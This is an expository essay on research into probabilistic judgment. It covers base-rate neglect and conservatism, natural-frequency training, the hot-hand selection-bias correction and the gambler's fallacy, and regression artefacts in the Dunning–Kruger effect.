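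In 1980 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel wrote that the robustness and generality of the base-rate fallacy were "matters of established fact". Her article didn't mention conservatism, which she had dismissed in an earlier report as a fluke of Edwards's method. Edwards said nothing about the new research for years because he thought it was a fad. In 1983 he wrote that he was ashamed of having helped start it.

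### How one person can make both errors

The two findings look contradictory, but they don't have to be. Bayes' rule gives full weight to the starting odds and full weight to the evidence. Suppose that people give each of them some other weight:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{starting odds})^a \times (\text{strength of evidence})^b.$$

The strength of the evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds. Bayes' rule is the case in which $a$, the exponent on the starting odds, and $b$, the exponent on the strength of the evidence, are both 1. Base-rate neglect means that $a$ is below 1. Conservatism is more ambiguous because, as *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out, a person who adjusts the odds too little may be overweighting the base rate or underweighting the evidence. Edwards's coin toss made the starting odds 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so for the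 first chip at least, people must have underweighted the evidence rather than overweighted the base rate, as Edwards thought they did.

A person can have both weights too low. According to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022), earlier research suggests that people tend to have this pattern, although it varies with the person and the situation. A hypothetical person with both weights too low might have $a$ and $b$ equal to one half.

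| Problem | Starting odds | Evidence multiplies the odds by | Correct answer | This person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight red chips and four blue | 1 to 1 | 30 | 97% | 84% |
| Positive test, disease with a 10% base rate | 1 to 9 | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Positive test, disease with a 1% base rate | 1 to 99 | 10 | 9% | 24% |

This person's answers have all moved towards 50 per cent. That shift alone makes the person look conservative with the chips and seem to neglect the base rate with the rare disease, and it produces the right answer by luck in Gigerenzer's example. Demonstrations of base-rate neglect usually involve low base rates, where a shift towards the middle looks like neglect. Random error can have a similar effect, because noisy estimates tend to lie closer to the middle of the scale than the correct answers do.

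Real answers are messier than the invented ones. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) describes an experiment with a wider range of problems than usual. About 12 per cent of the predictions agreed with Bayes' rule and 5 per cent ignored the base rate. Another 25 per cent fell between those two answers, as expected if people use the base rate but give it too little weight. The remaining 57 per cent fell outside that range. On average, people gave the base rate a little under half the weight Bayes' rule requires, so "neglect" fairly describes the average tendency but not most individual answers.

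In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (Michael, not Richard) propose that people know which way to revise a belief but not exactly how much. If so, people should make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, and they found this pattern in abstract experiments, in a more naturalistic one, and in sports betting and financial markets. The direction of the error also depends on what people are asked to judge. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that participants underreacted to information when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted to it when they forecast what would come next.

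### The review of 604 experiments

Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute much of the change in results to the move from experience to description. A contrast between two famous experiments could be a coincidence, so they checked whether the two research programmes differed in general.

For the 1960s, they started with the 110 references in Peterson and Beach's review and used every study they could find that reported original data. This gave them 163 experiments, excluding one on rats. They added the 30 experiments in the four articles that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973. For later work, they relied on other people's reviews of research on Bayesian reasoning, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring, and framing (how the wording of a choice affects it). Lejarraga and a second rater, Ana Sofia Morais, coded every experiment separately and then met to settle disagreements. Lejarraga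 knew the hypothesis, but there is little room for bias in coding whether an experiment used real dice.

In the 1960s, 66 per cent of the experiments used physical objects such as chips or cards and the rest described the problem, leaving aside a dozen that did both. In Kahneman and Tversky's articles, only 3 per cent of the experiments used physical objects. Over half of the earlier experiments gave feedback and 40 per cent included practice, while none of Kahneman and Tversky's gave feedback and only 7 per cent included practice. The share of experiments that asked about people rose from 3 per cent to 78 per cent.

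Researchers in all four lines of research still usually used described problems, and they rarely gave participants practice or feedback. Each participant gave so few answers that they had little chance to learn.

| Research | Experiments | Median answers per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Beach's review, 1967 | 163 | 77.5 |
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–73 | 30 | 3 |
| Bayesian reasoning, after 1974 | about 180 | 7 |
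| Conjunction fallacy, after 1983 | 43 | 16 |
| Anchoring, after 1974 | 96 | 7 |
| Framing, 1981 to about 1991 | 92 | 4.5 |

Part of the reason may be that written questions are cheap and quick to use. They need no laboratory or equipment, and each morning Kahneman could analyse the answers that students in Oregon had given the day before. Researchers' preference for citing reports of poor performance may also have contributed. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, report that among articles from 1972 to 1981, those that found poor performance were cited almost six times as often as those that found good performance.

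Lejarraga and Hertwig also looked for other explanations. The two programmes paid participants about equally often, in 37 and 33 per cent of experiments, and differences in the type or expertise of participants did not explain the results. The researchers had less success checking whether the programmes had studied the same kinds of judgement, because the raters often disagreed about how to classify Kahneman and Tversky's tasks.

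The review shows that the method changed, but not that this change caused the gloomier conclusions, because the standard of success changed too. Edwards was satisfied with answers that moved in the right direction, and even with practice, his participants got the size of the change wrong. Accuracy also can't be compared across the original studies, because Edwards plotted hundreds of estimates for each person, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one median for each group.

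### Learning from experience

Later experiments address the causal question by presenting the same problem in both forms. In a study of medical screening by Armstrong and Spaniol, 80 younger and 80 older adults either read the statistics or watched a slideshow of representative patients. Those who read the statistics made errors about five times as large. In another experiment, which Lejarraga and Hertwig also report, adults gave the correct probability in 18 per cent of their answers after a description and in 79 per cent after experience.

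That is an enormous difference, but the slideshow task is also easier. Someone who watches a series of patients can notice that about half of those with positive tests turned out to be ill, and report that. This proportion already reflects both the base rate and the hit rate, so they don't need to combine the two. The result shows that people can reach the Bayesian answer without a formula, but not that they would combine the separate pieces of information correctly if they had learned each one by experience.

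Some evidence suggests that people use base rates they have learned from experience. In one study, participants looked at photographs of people and guessed whether each person supported the use of seat belts. Those who had learned from feedback that 80 per cent were supporters guessed "for" about 80 per cent of the time, while those without feedback guessed "for" about half the time. Doctors who had learned from their own patients that pneumonia was rare relied heavily on this when making diagnoses.

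Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, use the same distinction to explain why babies can seem better at statistics than adults. In a typical experiment, a researcher draws several balls from a closed box and then opens it. Eight-month-old babies look longer if the contents don't match the sample, for instance when mostly red balls came out of a box of mostly white ones. Babies can't be given word problems, so every study of them relies on experience. But being surprised by an unlikely sample is much easier than putting a number on the chance of disease, so the comparison with adults makes babies look better at statistics than they are.

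Experience also produces errors. A person who has seen only a few cases may never have seen a rare event, and people who choose between gambles after sampling the outcomes tend to give rare events too little weight, whereas people who read a description of the gambles tend to give them too much. Experience also doesn't eliminate hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were.

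### Training, and how much it helps

Describing a problem in natural frequencies can give readers some of the advantages of learning from experience. In the best-known demonstration, Gigerenzer (2011) asked 160 gynaecologists at a training session about a woman with a positive mammogram, in a region where 1 per cent of women have breast cancer. The test detects 90 per cent of cancers and is also positive for 9 per cent of women without cancer. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of these test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 others. Her chance of having cancer is therefore 9 in 98, or about 9 per cent. Sixty per cent of the gynaecologists thought it was between 80 and 90 per cent, 19 per cent thought it was 1 per cent, and 21 per cent got it right. After they had learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87 per cent got it right.

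Final-year medical students improved almost as much, from 23 to 88 per cent. College students who took a two-hour course improved from 10 to 90 per cent and were still at 90 per cent three months later. Gigerenzer concludes that Bayesian reasoning is nothing like a visual illusion. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that education can barely correct people's biases.

Natural frequencies may not fully explain why people get better at Bayesian reasoning. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews several studies in which people learned to apply Bayes' rule to ordinary probabilities. In one, training in the formula raised accuracy from almost zero to about 60 per cent, but it fell to around 20 per cent within five weeks, while people trained with frequencies kept their gains. When the researchers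 offered a reward, however, the formula group stayed at about 70 per cent, and some said they had gone back and practised. South Korean medical students got about 86 per cent correct after either kind of training.

Training people to use natural frequencies is also very different from just rewriting a question. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled the results of many studies to reconcile twenty years of research on the format. About 4 per cent of people solved problems stated in probabilities, and 24 per cent solved the same kind of problem stated in natural frequencies. The new wording therefore multiplied the number of correct answers by six, but three-quarters of people still failed. Adding a diagram raised the success rates to 26 per cent for probabilities and 47 per cent for natural frequencies.

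In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) investigated why so many people fail. They gave 180 students in Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, problems stated in frequencies and in probabilities, and asked them to show their working. In 49 per cent of the frequency problems, the student converted the counts into probabilities. Only 9 per cent of those solutions were correct, compared with 61 per cent when the student kept the frequencies. In the probability problems, students who switched to frequencies got 53 per cent right, while those who didn't got 13 per cent.

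The students chose their own method, but the better mathematicians did not favour frequencies. The strongest group used them in 32 per cent of their solutions and the others in 35 per cent. Weber and colleagues attribute the low use of frequencies to habit, since German schools teach students to calculate with probabilities. Many of these failures therefore come from schooling rather than a limit of the mind. Schooling can't explain all of them, though, because 39 per cent of the solutions that did use the given frequencies were wrong. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites evidence that performance drops sharply once a problem needs more than one arithmetical operation, however simple.

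### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer's explanation of the format effect comes from a wider theory, ecological rationality, the view that a way of judging is good or bad only relative to the environment in which people use it. He and Ulrich Hoffrage compared the mind to a pocket calculator designed for Arabic numerals. The calculator fails if someone enters Roman numerals, but that doesn't show that it can't add. On their account, people learned about chance for most of human history by meeting one case after another, so the mind works with counts rather than percentages, which are a recent invention.

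The theory also implies that people who count cases as they come can sensibly ignore base rates. Suppose that a doctor has no books and remembers only her own patients. Of the 18 who had a certain symptom, 9 had the disease, so she can estimate that half of patients with the symptom have it. She can forget how many healthy patients she has seen, because the 9 and the 18 already reflect the base rate. Ignoring base rates leads to errors only when she reads a hit rate (the share of people with the disease who have the symptom) in a leaflet, where the base rate is a separate number.

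Critics accept that natural frequencies help but deny that the mind is specially suited to counts. They argue, as Kahneman and Tversky did about the frequency version of the Linda problem, that frequency wording makes it easier to see which group lies inside which. On that view, any format that shows the groups clearly should work. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues used diagrams to train some students with frequencies and others with chances, and the two groups improved about equally. In another study that Fenwick and colleagues review, advanced medical students using a diagram that already contained the relevant numbers solved 70 to 73 per cent of the problems stated in probabilities and 80 per cent of those stated in frequencies.

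These results count against the strong claim that the mind evolved to accept only frequencies. However, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage never said that people couldn't learn to use probabilities, and they had themselves mentioned the relations between groups. The broader point about environments still holds, because it requires only that the same person does well with one presentation and badly with another. But a gynaecologist who tells a patient that she probably has cancer, when the chance is 9 per cent, has still made a serious mistake, however the mind evolved.

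### Why described problems still matter

Errors on described problems matter outside the laboratory too. Lejarraga and Hertwig themselves point out that people now meet more written statistics than ever before, for example in weather forecasts and the leaflets inside packets of medicine. Often people have no alternative to a written description. A patient, for instance, can't learn how accurate a cancer test is by taking it a few hundred times.

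These descriptions are often poor. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives the example of the claim that mammogram screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by a quarter, which means that one fewer woman in every 1,000 dies of the disease. Both versions are true, but a woman who reads only the first cannot tell how large the benefit is.

Experience does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. The gynaecologists presumably saw positive mammograms in their work, yet nearly four in five gave the wrong answer to a question about one. Perhaps they rarely found out which of their patients had cancer, and experience without feedback teaches very little. That would support the view that people learn well from good feedback, but it would also mean that many professionals don't get any.

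Outside the laboratory, people usually have both descriptions and experience, and must combine them. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of investors, who can read summaries of past returns but also remember their own gains and losses and hear about other people's. In experiments with real stock-market data, the returns participants had experienced affected their decisions more than the returns they had read about. A clear description may therefore have little effect on someone whose own experience contradicts it, even if that experience is a small, unrepresentative sample.

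## The hot hand and a mistake in the researchers' statistics

Small samples can mislead researchers as well as investors. Most basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that this belief was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and for about thirty years most researchers agreed.

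Gilovich and his colleagues traced this illusion to the belief that small samples resemble the population, a belief that Tversky and Kahneman had already found in research psychologists. Someone who expects hits and misses to alternate fairly evenly will think a run of four hits is too long to be luck, although such runs often happen by chance. They added that watching more basketball wouldn't help, because a fan who sees streaks in random sequences will go on seeing them in every game. Professional coaches rejected the finding, and Thaler and Sunstein took this as a sign of how powerful the illusion was.

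### The 1985 study

Gilovich and his colleagues had three sets of shooting records. The first covered shots during play by nine Philadelphia 76ers at 48 home games. These players shot slightly worse after making shots, but this result is hard to interpret because opponents have a reason to guard a successful shooter more closely. The second covered free throws by nine Boston Celtics. A player takes free throws undefended after a foul, but they usually come in pairs, and few fans would call one successful shot a streak.

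The most important evidence was an experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Most took 100 undefended shots from a distance at which they could expect to make about half, changing position after every shot. For each player, the researchers compared the success rate after at least three straight hits with the rate after at least three straight misses. The averages were 49 per cent after hits and 45 per cent after misses. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the researchers concluded that there was no hot hand.

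### Three flips of a coin

The economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this comparison is biased against finding a hot hand. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of each flip that immediately follows heads.

| Sequence | Results written down | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
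| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the eight sequences contain a flip that follows a head. They are equally likely, so the share of heads to expect is the average of the six:

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1}{6} = \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.42.$$

The coin is fair, and the middle column contains four heads and four tails. The average still comes out below the one half that nearly everyone expects, because it gives each sequence the same weight, however many results the sequence has. A flip is recorded only when the flip before it is a head, so the recorded heads collect in the sequences with more results. HHH, which has two recorded heads, counts no more than HTH, which has one recorded tail.

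A psychologist who calculates a percentage for each player and then averages those percentages does the same thing. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35 per cent.

After a run of misses, the bias goes the other way and makes players look better than they are. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50 per cent chance of going in, should therefore appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. So a player who still makes half of his shots after a run of hits is doing better than a coin would. The Cornell players did 4 points better after hits than after misses, which is 12 points above the difference expected from a coin.

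### The corrected results

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures using his or her own success rate, the average gap was 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. (Gigerenzer, who cited the paper before it was published, gave 11.) For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points above the median one. Nineteen of the 25 players with enough data shot better after hits, up from 15 before the correction.

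They checked this with a permutation test, which needs no correction. The test calculates the gap for every possible order of one player's hits and misses. These reordered records have the same bias as the real one, so the bias can't explain an unusually large gap in the real record. The results again supported a hot hand.

However, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found that most of this evidence came from one person. That player, Shooter 109, missed the first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Gilovich and his colleagues had noticed this player but pointed out that chance alone would produce about one significant result in 26. That doesn't explain a record this extreme, since only about one in 10,000 random reorderings of the same shots had as large a gap in success rate between shots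 after a hit and shots after a miss. But of Ritzwoller and Romano's eight tests on the whole group, four were significant with Shooter 109 included and only one without.

Ritzwoller and Romano also calculated how many shots an experiment would need to detect streaky shooting. Suppose that half of all players are streaky, and that a streaky player's chance of scoring rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits and falls by 3.8 after three misses. They regard this as about the most one could realistically expect, given how much NBA players differ from each other. Their formula implies that an experiment would need roughly 17,000 shots to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. The Cornell players took about 2,500, so the 1985 experiment was far too small to show that the hot hand doesn't exist, whatever statistics the researchers used. It was also too small to show how large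 the effect is.

Miller and Sanjurjo applied their correction to the other controlled shooting studies they could find.

| Players | Shots per player | Corrected gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players | 40 | 18 |
| Cornell players | 100 for most | 13 |
| NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | 8 |
| Former college players | 540 | 7 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 900 or more | 4 |

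The Olympic study shows how much the correction can matter. Its players did about 2 percentage points worse after hits, but with only 40 flips, a coin would do 20 points worse on average. Without the correction, the result looked like another failure to find a hot hand.

The estimates get smaller as the records get longer. Long records need less correction and contain less noise, so the bottom two rows are probably the most reliable, although they come from only six and eight players. In a later paper, *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) concede that the reversal had rested largely on one statistic and on too little data to test individual players. They report strong evidence of a hot hand across four controlled experiments, and in the same players in sessions over six months.

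Even the corrected figures may be too low. Three hits in a row are only a weak sign that a player is hot, because players who aren't hot also make three in a row. Imagine a player who makes 65 per cent of shots when hot and 45 per cent otherwise, and who is hot a quarter of the time. After three hits, this player has only about a one in two chance of being hot. If hot spells last much longer than three shots, the player will make about 55 per cent of shots after three hits and 47 per cent after three misses. The measured difference is then 8 points instead of the real 20, and in a record of 100 shots the selection bias would hide most or all of it.

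Ritzwoller and Romano would probably call a 20-point change in form unrealistic. Their upper limit assumes that one player's form varies less than ability varies between players. That assumption is plausible, but it is close to what the experiments were meant to find out.

### Evidence from games

The original belief was about games, although experiments give cleaner data. Lantis and Nesson (2019), in *Hot Shots*, analysed about 516,000 free throws and two million shots during play from 12 NBA seasons. Players who had made their last free throw were about 2 percentage points more likely to make the next, and those who had made four in a row were 4.5 points more likely. Jeremy Arkes had earlier found an effect of 2 to 3 points in one season of free throws, according to *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026).

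Lantis and Nesson found no hot hand in shots during play. After they allowed for the difficulty of the current and previous shots, making one shot didn't change the chance of making the next, and making three in a row lowered it by 0.6 percentage points. Yet both teams behaved as though the hot hand were real. A player who had just scored was more likely to take his team's next shot, and he took his own next shot sooner and from farther away. The defending team made more substitutions and called more time-outs. As a result, the shooter's team could expect to score 0.017 fewer points from its next shot.

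Close defending might be hiding a real hot hand. Lantis and Nesson had data on the nearest defender for two of the seasons and found no hot hand when they included it, but no data set records everything a defence does.

The difference between free throws and other shots may come from repeating the same movement. In the NBA's three-point contest, players take 25 shots from five places in one minute. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, found that making a shot improved a player's chances only if the next one was from the same place. That would explain why the effect appears in free throws and not in open play, where players seldom repeat a shot exactly. Repetition fits the Cornell result less well, because those players moved after every shot.

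Other researchers have found the effect in some cases but not others. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The 'hot hand' is a real basketball phenomenon*, report that only some players have streaks. *How to build your latent Markov model* (2024) treats a handball team's or player's form as a hidden quantity that changes over time. It finds signs of a hot hand in seven-metre throws but calls the overall evidence mixed. Tversky and Gilovich argued in 1989 that evidence from other sports is irrelevant, because a belief about basketball is an illusion if basketball has no hot hand. *From streaks to synergies* (2026) describes the hot hand as "partially rehabilitated", which seems about right.

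### Do people still overestimate it?

Even if the hot hand exists, people may overestimate its strength. This is a weaker criticism than the one researchers made in 1985, when they treated any belief in the hot hand as an error. The economist Daniel Benjamin, whom Ritzwoller and Romano quote, wrote in 2019 that the correction reopens the question of whether people overestimate the hot hand but does not answer it.

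Molyneux (2017) argued on the statistician Andrew Gelman's website that experiments hardly matter, because fans believe they see the hot hand in real games. In his baseball example, fans expect a batter with ten hits in his last 20 attempts to be more likely than usual to get a hit on the next, and he says "we know these beliefs are wrong". That claim is too strong even for baseball, since Lantis and Nesson cite a study by Green and Zwiebel that found a hot hand in batting. A sceptic in the magazine Significance accepts that the effect may exist but guesses that a winning streak raises a baseball team's chance of winning its next game only from 0.500 to about 0.501.

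Miller and Sanjurjo reply that people can detect real differences. In the 1985 study, the Cornell players also bet on whether shots would go in, and Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that the bettors couldn't predict the results. But the researchers had tested each bettor separately, which made a modest ability hard to detect. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bettors' data, they found that players made shots about 7 percentage points more often when bettors had expected them to go in. In their Spanish study, players who hadn't watched the experiment ranked their teammates by how much each one improved after three hits. Their rankings matched the results well, with an average correlation of 0.6.

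These findings show that players know something about who gets hot and when, but not that they know how large the effect is. Someone can rank teammates correctly and still exaggerate every difference between them. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that no existing measure of belief is directly comparable with the measurements of shooting. A proper test would ask people to put a number on the effect and compare it with a precise estimate for the same players and kind of shot. Until somebody does that, the best evidence of exaggeration is the behaviour of NBA teams, which respond to a hot hand that Lantis and Nesson couldn't find.

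### Heads, tails and the gambler's fallacy

A common intuition about coins is also partly right because of the arithmetic of short sequences. Most people think heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely to turn up than three heads (HHH). Kahneman and Tversky counted this as an error, because any particular sequence of three flips has a one in eight chance. In 2009 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out that the intuition is correct for someone who watches more than three flips.

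Four flips can produce 16 sequences. HHT appears in four of them (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT), while HHH appears in only three (HHHH, HHHT and THHH). Each string occurs four times in total, but HHHH contains HHH twice, so fewer sequences include HHH.

The difference is larger in waiting times. HHT takes eight flips on average to appear, and HHH takes 14. Someone waiting for HHT who has two heads and then flips a third still needs only a tail, because the last two flips are still heads, but someone waiting for HHH who gets a tail at that point has to start again. In 20 flips, HHHH has about a 50 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and HHHT about 75 per cent.

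People also think that irregular strings are more likely than regular ones, and the average waiting times are again consistent with this belief. HTTHTH takes an average of 66 flips to appear (Gigerenzer's figure of 64 is slightly too low), HTHTHT takes 84, and HHHHHH takes 126. Gigerenzer calls this an "astonishingly fine-tuned sensitivity" to small samples and counts it among the cases where researchers saw a bias that wasn't there.

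That goes further than the arithmetic supports. The intuition is right about which string a person is more likely to see at least once in a longer sequence. It is wrong if there are only three flips, or if the question is how often each string will appear on average. People may also be getting the right answer for another reason. Gigerenzer reports that people consider a string more likely when its numbers of heads and tails are closer to equal. By that rule they should favour HTHTHT over HHHHHT, whereas an intuition finely tuned to waiting times would favour HHHHHT, which takes an average of 64 flips to first appear, compared with 84 for HTHTHT.

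The gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is more likely on the next flip after three heads in a row, is still wrong. Once the three heads have happened, the only possibilities left are HHHH and HHHT, which are equally likely no matter how many flips the gambler has watched before.

Betting on tails after every head earns nothing on average, even though the average proportion of heads following heads in the table of three flips is below one half. A gambler who bets a dollar each time wins a dollar in THT, HTT and HTH, loses a dollar in THH, loses two in HHH and breaks even in HHT. There are three winning sessions and two losing ones, but the total profit is zero. Someone who remembers how many sessions went well, but not how many bets each one contained, could easily think the method works. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that this neglect of sample size may help explain why the gambler's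 fallacy persists despite experience. They also note that if clients judge a forecaster only by the percentage of correct predictions over three months, the forecaster could beat chance on that measure by predicting a reversal after every streak, even if share prices are completely unpredictable.

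## The Dunning–Kruger effect and random error that looks like bias

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves far more than people who do well. The psychologists who discovered it thought that unskilled people lack the skill they would need to notice their mistakes. Other researchers easily get the same pattern, but they have argued about this explanation since 2002. Random error has made the effect look much larger than it is, whereas in the hot-hand research a statistical bias hid an effect that was probably real.

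### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. In the humour study, 65 students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely they agreed with a panel of professional comedians. (Eight comedians replied, but the researchers dropped one who didn't agree with the rest.) Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than only about 12 per cent of the group, but they put their own sense of humour at the 58th.

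The other tests, which had definite right answers, were 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, 20 grammar questions, and ten versions of Wason's four-card puzzle. Afterwards, students estimated their percentile and how many questions they had answered correctly.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Top quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated score |
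|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45 | 12, 62 | 86, 68 | 9.6, 14.2 (of 20) |
| Grammar | 84 | 10, 61 | 89, 70 | 9.2, 12.9 (of 20) |
| Four-card puzzles | 140 | 13, 53 | 90, 79 | 0.3, 5.5 (of 10) |

Kruger and Dunning argued that the unskilled have a "dual burden". A person needs the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one, so someone without it makes mistakes and can't see them. They didn't apply this to every skill. A basketball coach may understand dunking and know that he can't do it, and most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs.

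To test the explanation, they invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar group back to mark five other students' tests. The top students' marks correlated at 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom students' marks at 0.37. Seeing other people's work also led the top students to raise their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students didn't lower theirs. The top students had apparently assumed everybody else found the test easy too.

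The training experiment used the four-card puzzles. After the test, a random half of the students had a ten-minute lesson in the logic of the puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and estimated their results again. The 19 trained students in the bottom quarter cut their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0 and their estimated rank from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. The 18 untrained ones raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

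This is good evidence that people can't judge their own answers when they don't know the rule. But the lesson almost gave them the answers, so it isn't surprising that they could then find their mistakes. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because most people find the same wrong answer convincing. Someone who applies the wrong rule will get all ten versions wrong without suspecting a mistake. On a test with more varied questions, people who do badly often know that they are guessing.

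### Regression toward the mean

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of an imperfect estimate to lie closer to the average than the quantity it estimates. If the Cornell students had taken a second grammar test, the bottom quarter would probably have done a little better on average without learning anything, because some of them had been unlucky the first time. A student's guess about their own rank works like a second, very noisy test.

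McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call the usual analysis "double dipping" because researchers use a student's score twice, first to assign the student to a quarter and then to judge whether the student's estimate was too high. A score lowered by bad luck can therefore both put a student in the bottom quarter and make the student look overconfident.

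To see how much of the 1999 pattern this can produce, suppose that people on average place themselves at the 65th percentile, and that their estimates rise by only 0.3 points for each point of true rank:

$$\text{estimated percentile} = 65 + 0.3 \times (\text{true percentile} - 50).$$

| Quarter | True percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 54 | +41 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61 | +24 |
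| Third | 62.5 | 69 | +6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76 | −11 |

This is close to what Kruger and Dunning found, even though the formula is the same for everybody. People in the bottom quarter know as little about their own rank as everyone else does, but a guess of about 60 is much further from the truth for them.

Kruger and Dunning considered regression but rejected it as the main cause, partly because the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's, whereas regression alone should affect both ends equally. It would do so if people placed themselves at the 50th percentile on average. When the average is 65, regression alone produces errors of 41 and 11 points, also a ratio of nearly four to one.

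### The better-than-average effect

The extra 15 points in the formula are the better-than-average effect, the tendency of the average person to claim to be above average. Business managers, for example, see themselves as more able than the typical manager. Most people can be better than the mean at a task, though not better than the median. If a few terrible drivers cause most of the accidents, most drivers have fewer accidents than the mean. Scientific American's claim that it is mathematically impossible for most people to be better than average is therefore true only if "average" means the median. The difference between mean and median can't explain overestimates given as percentiles, because true percentiles have to average about 50.

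According to *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), De Bondt and Thaler wrote in 1995 that overconfidence was perhaps the "most robust finding in the psychology of judgment". But the word covers several errors that don't always occur together. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimating one's own performance, overplacing oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own performance but think they are better than others, and on difficult tasks both errors reverse.

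Regression can explain this combination. *Regressive Judgment* points out that systematic biases arise when judgements of different things regress by different amounts. For example, everyone might expect a score of about 60 on a test that turns out to be easy, and get 90. People know much less about how others did than about how they did themselves, so they might guess 80 for themselves and 70 for everybody else. They have underestimated themselves and still believe that they did better than others. If the test is hard and everyone gets 30, they might guess 40 for themselves and 50 for everybody else.

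This matters for the Dunning–Kruger effect because the better-than-average effect determines whether the lowest or the highest scorers appear to misjudge themselves more. If a test is so hard that people place themselves at the 35th percentile on average, the bottom quarter is wrong by 11 points and the top quarter by 41. The same method could then have led psychologists to conclude that experts are unaware of their own skill.

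### The argument since 2002

Joachim Krueger (not the Kruger of the 1999 paper) and Mueller made the first detailed case for regression in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They repeated the research and found that the lowest and highest scorers' errors no longer differed in size when they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. The same happens in the formula above, where both ends are wrong by 26 points if the average estimate is 50 (no better-than-average effect), and everyone overestimates by 15 if the slope is 1 (no regression). Krueger and Mueller also found no sign that differences in metacognitive skill, the ability to judge one's own thinking, explained the errors.

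The original authors reanalysed their data and replied that regression alone did not explain the effect. Later researchers tried to correct for the unreliability of the tests and still disagreed. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths describe two such studies in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021). One favoured the original explanation, while in the other, measurement error accounted for most of the effect.

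Edward Nuhfer and his colleagues plotted random numbers. If self-estimates are unrelated to performance, every quarter of test-takers has the same average estimate, so the bottom quarter looks overconfident and the top quarter underconfident. According to an article from McGill University, the psychologist Patrick McKnight, who had been teaching the Dunning–Kruger effect to his students, repeated Nuhfer's simulations with different software and decided that the effect was an artefact.

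Some real data look almost like these simulations. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, discuss a study of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35 per cent right and the top quarter about 55 per cent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. The visitors apparently had almost no idea how much they knew. This is a real failure of self-knowledge rather than just an artefact, but the best and worst performers shared it.

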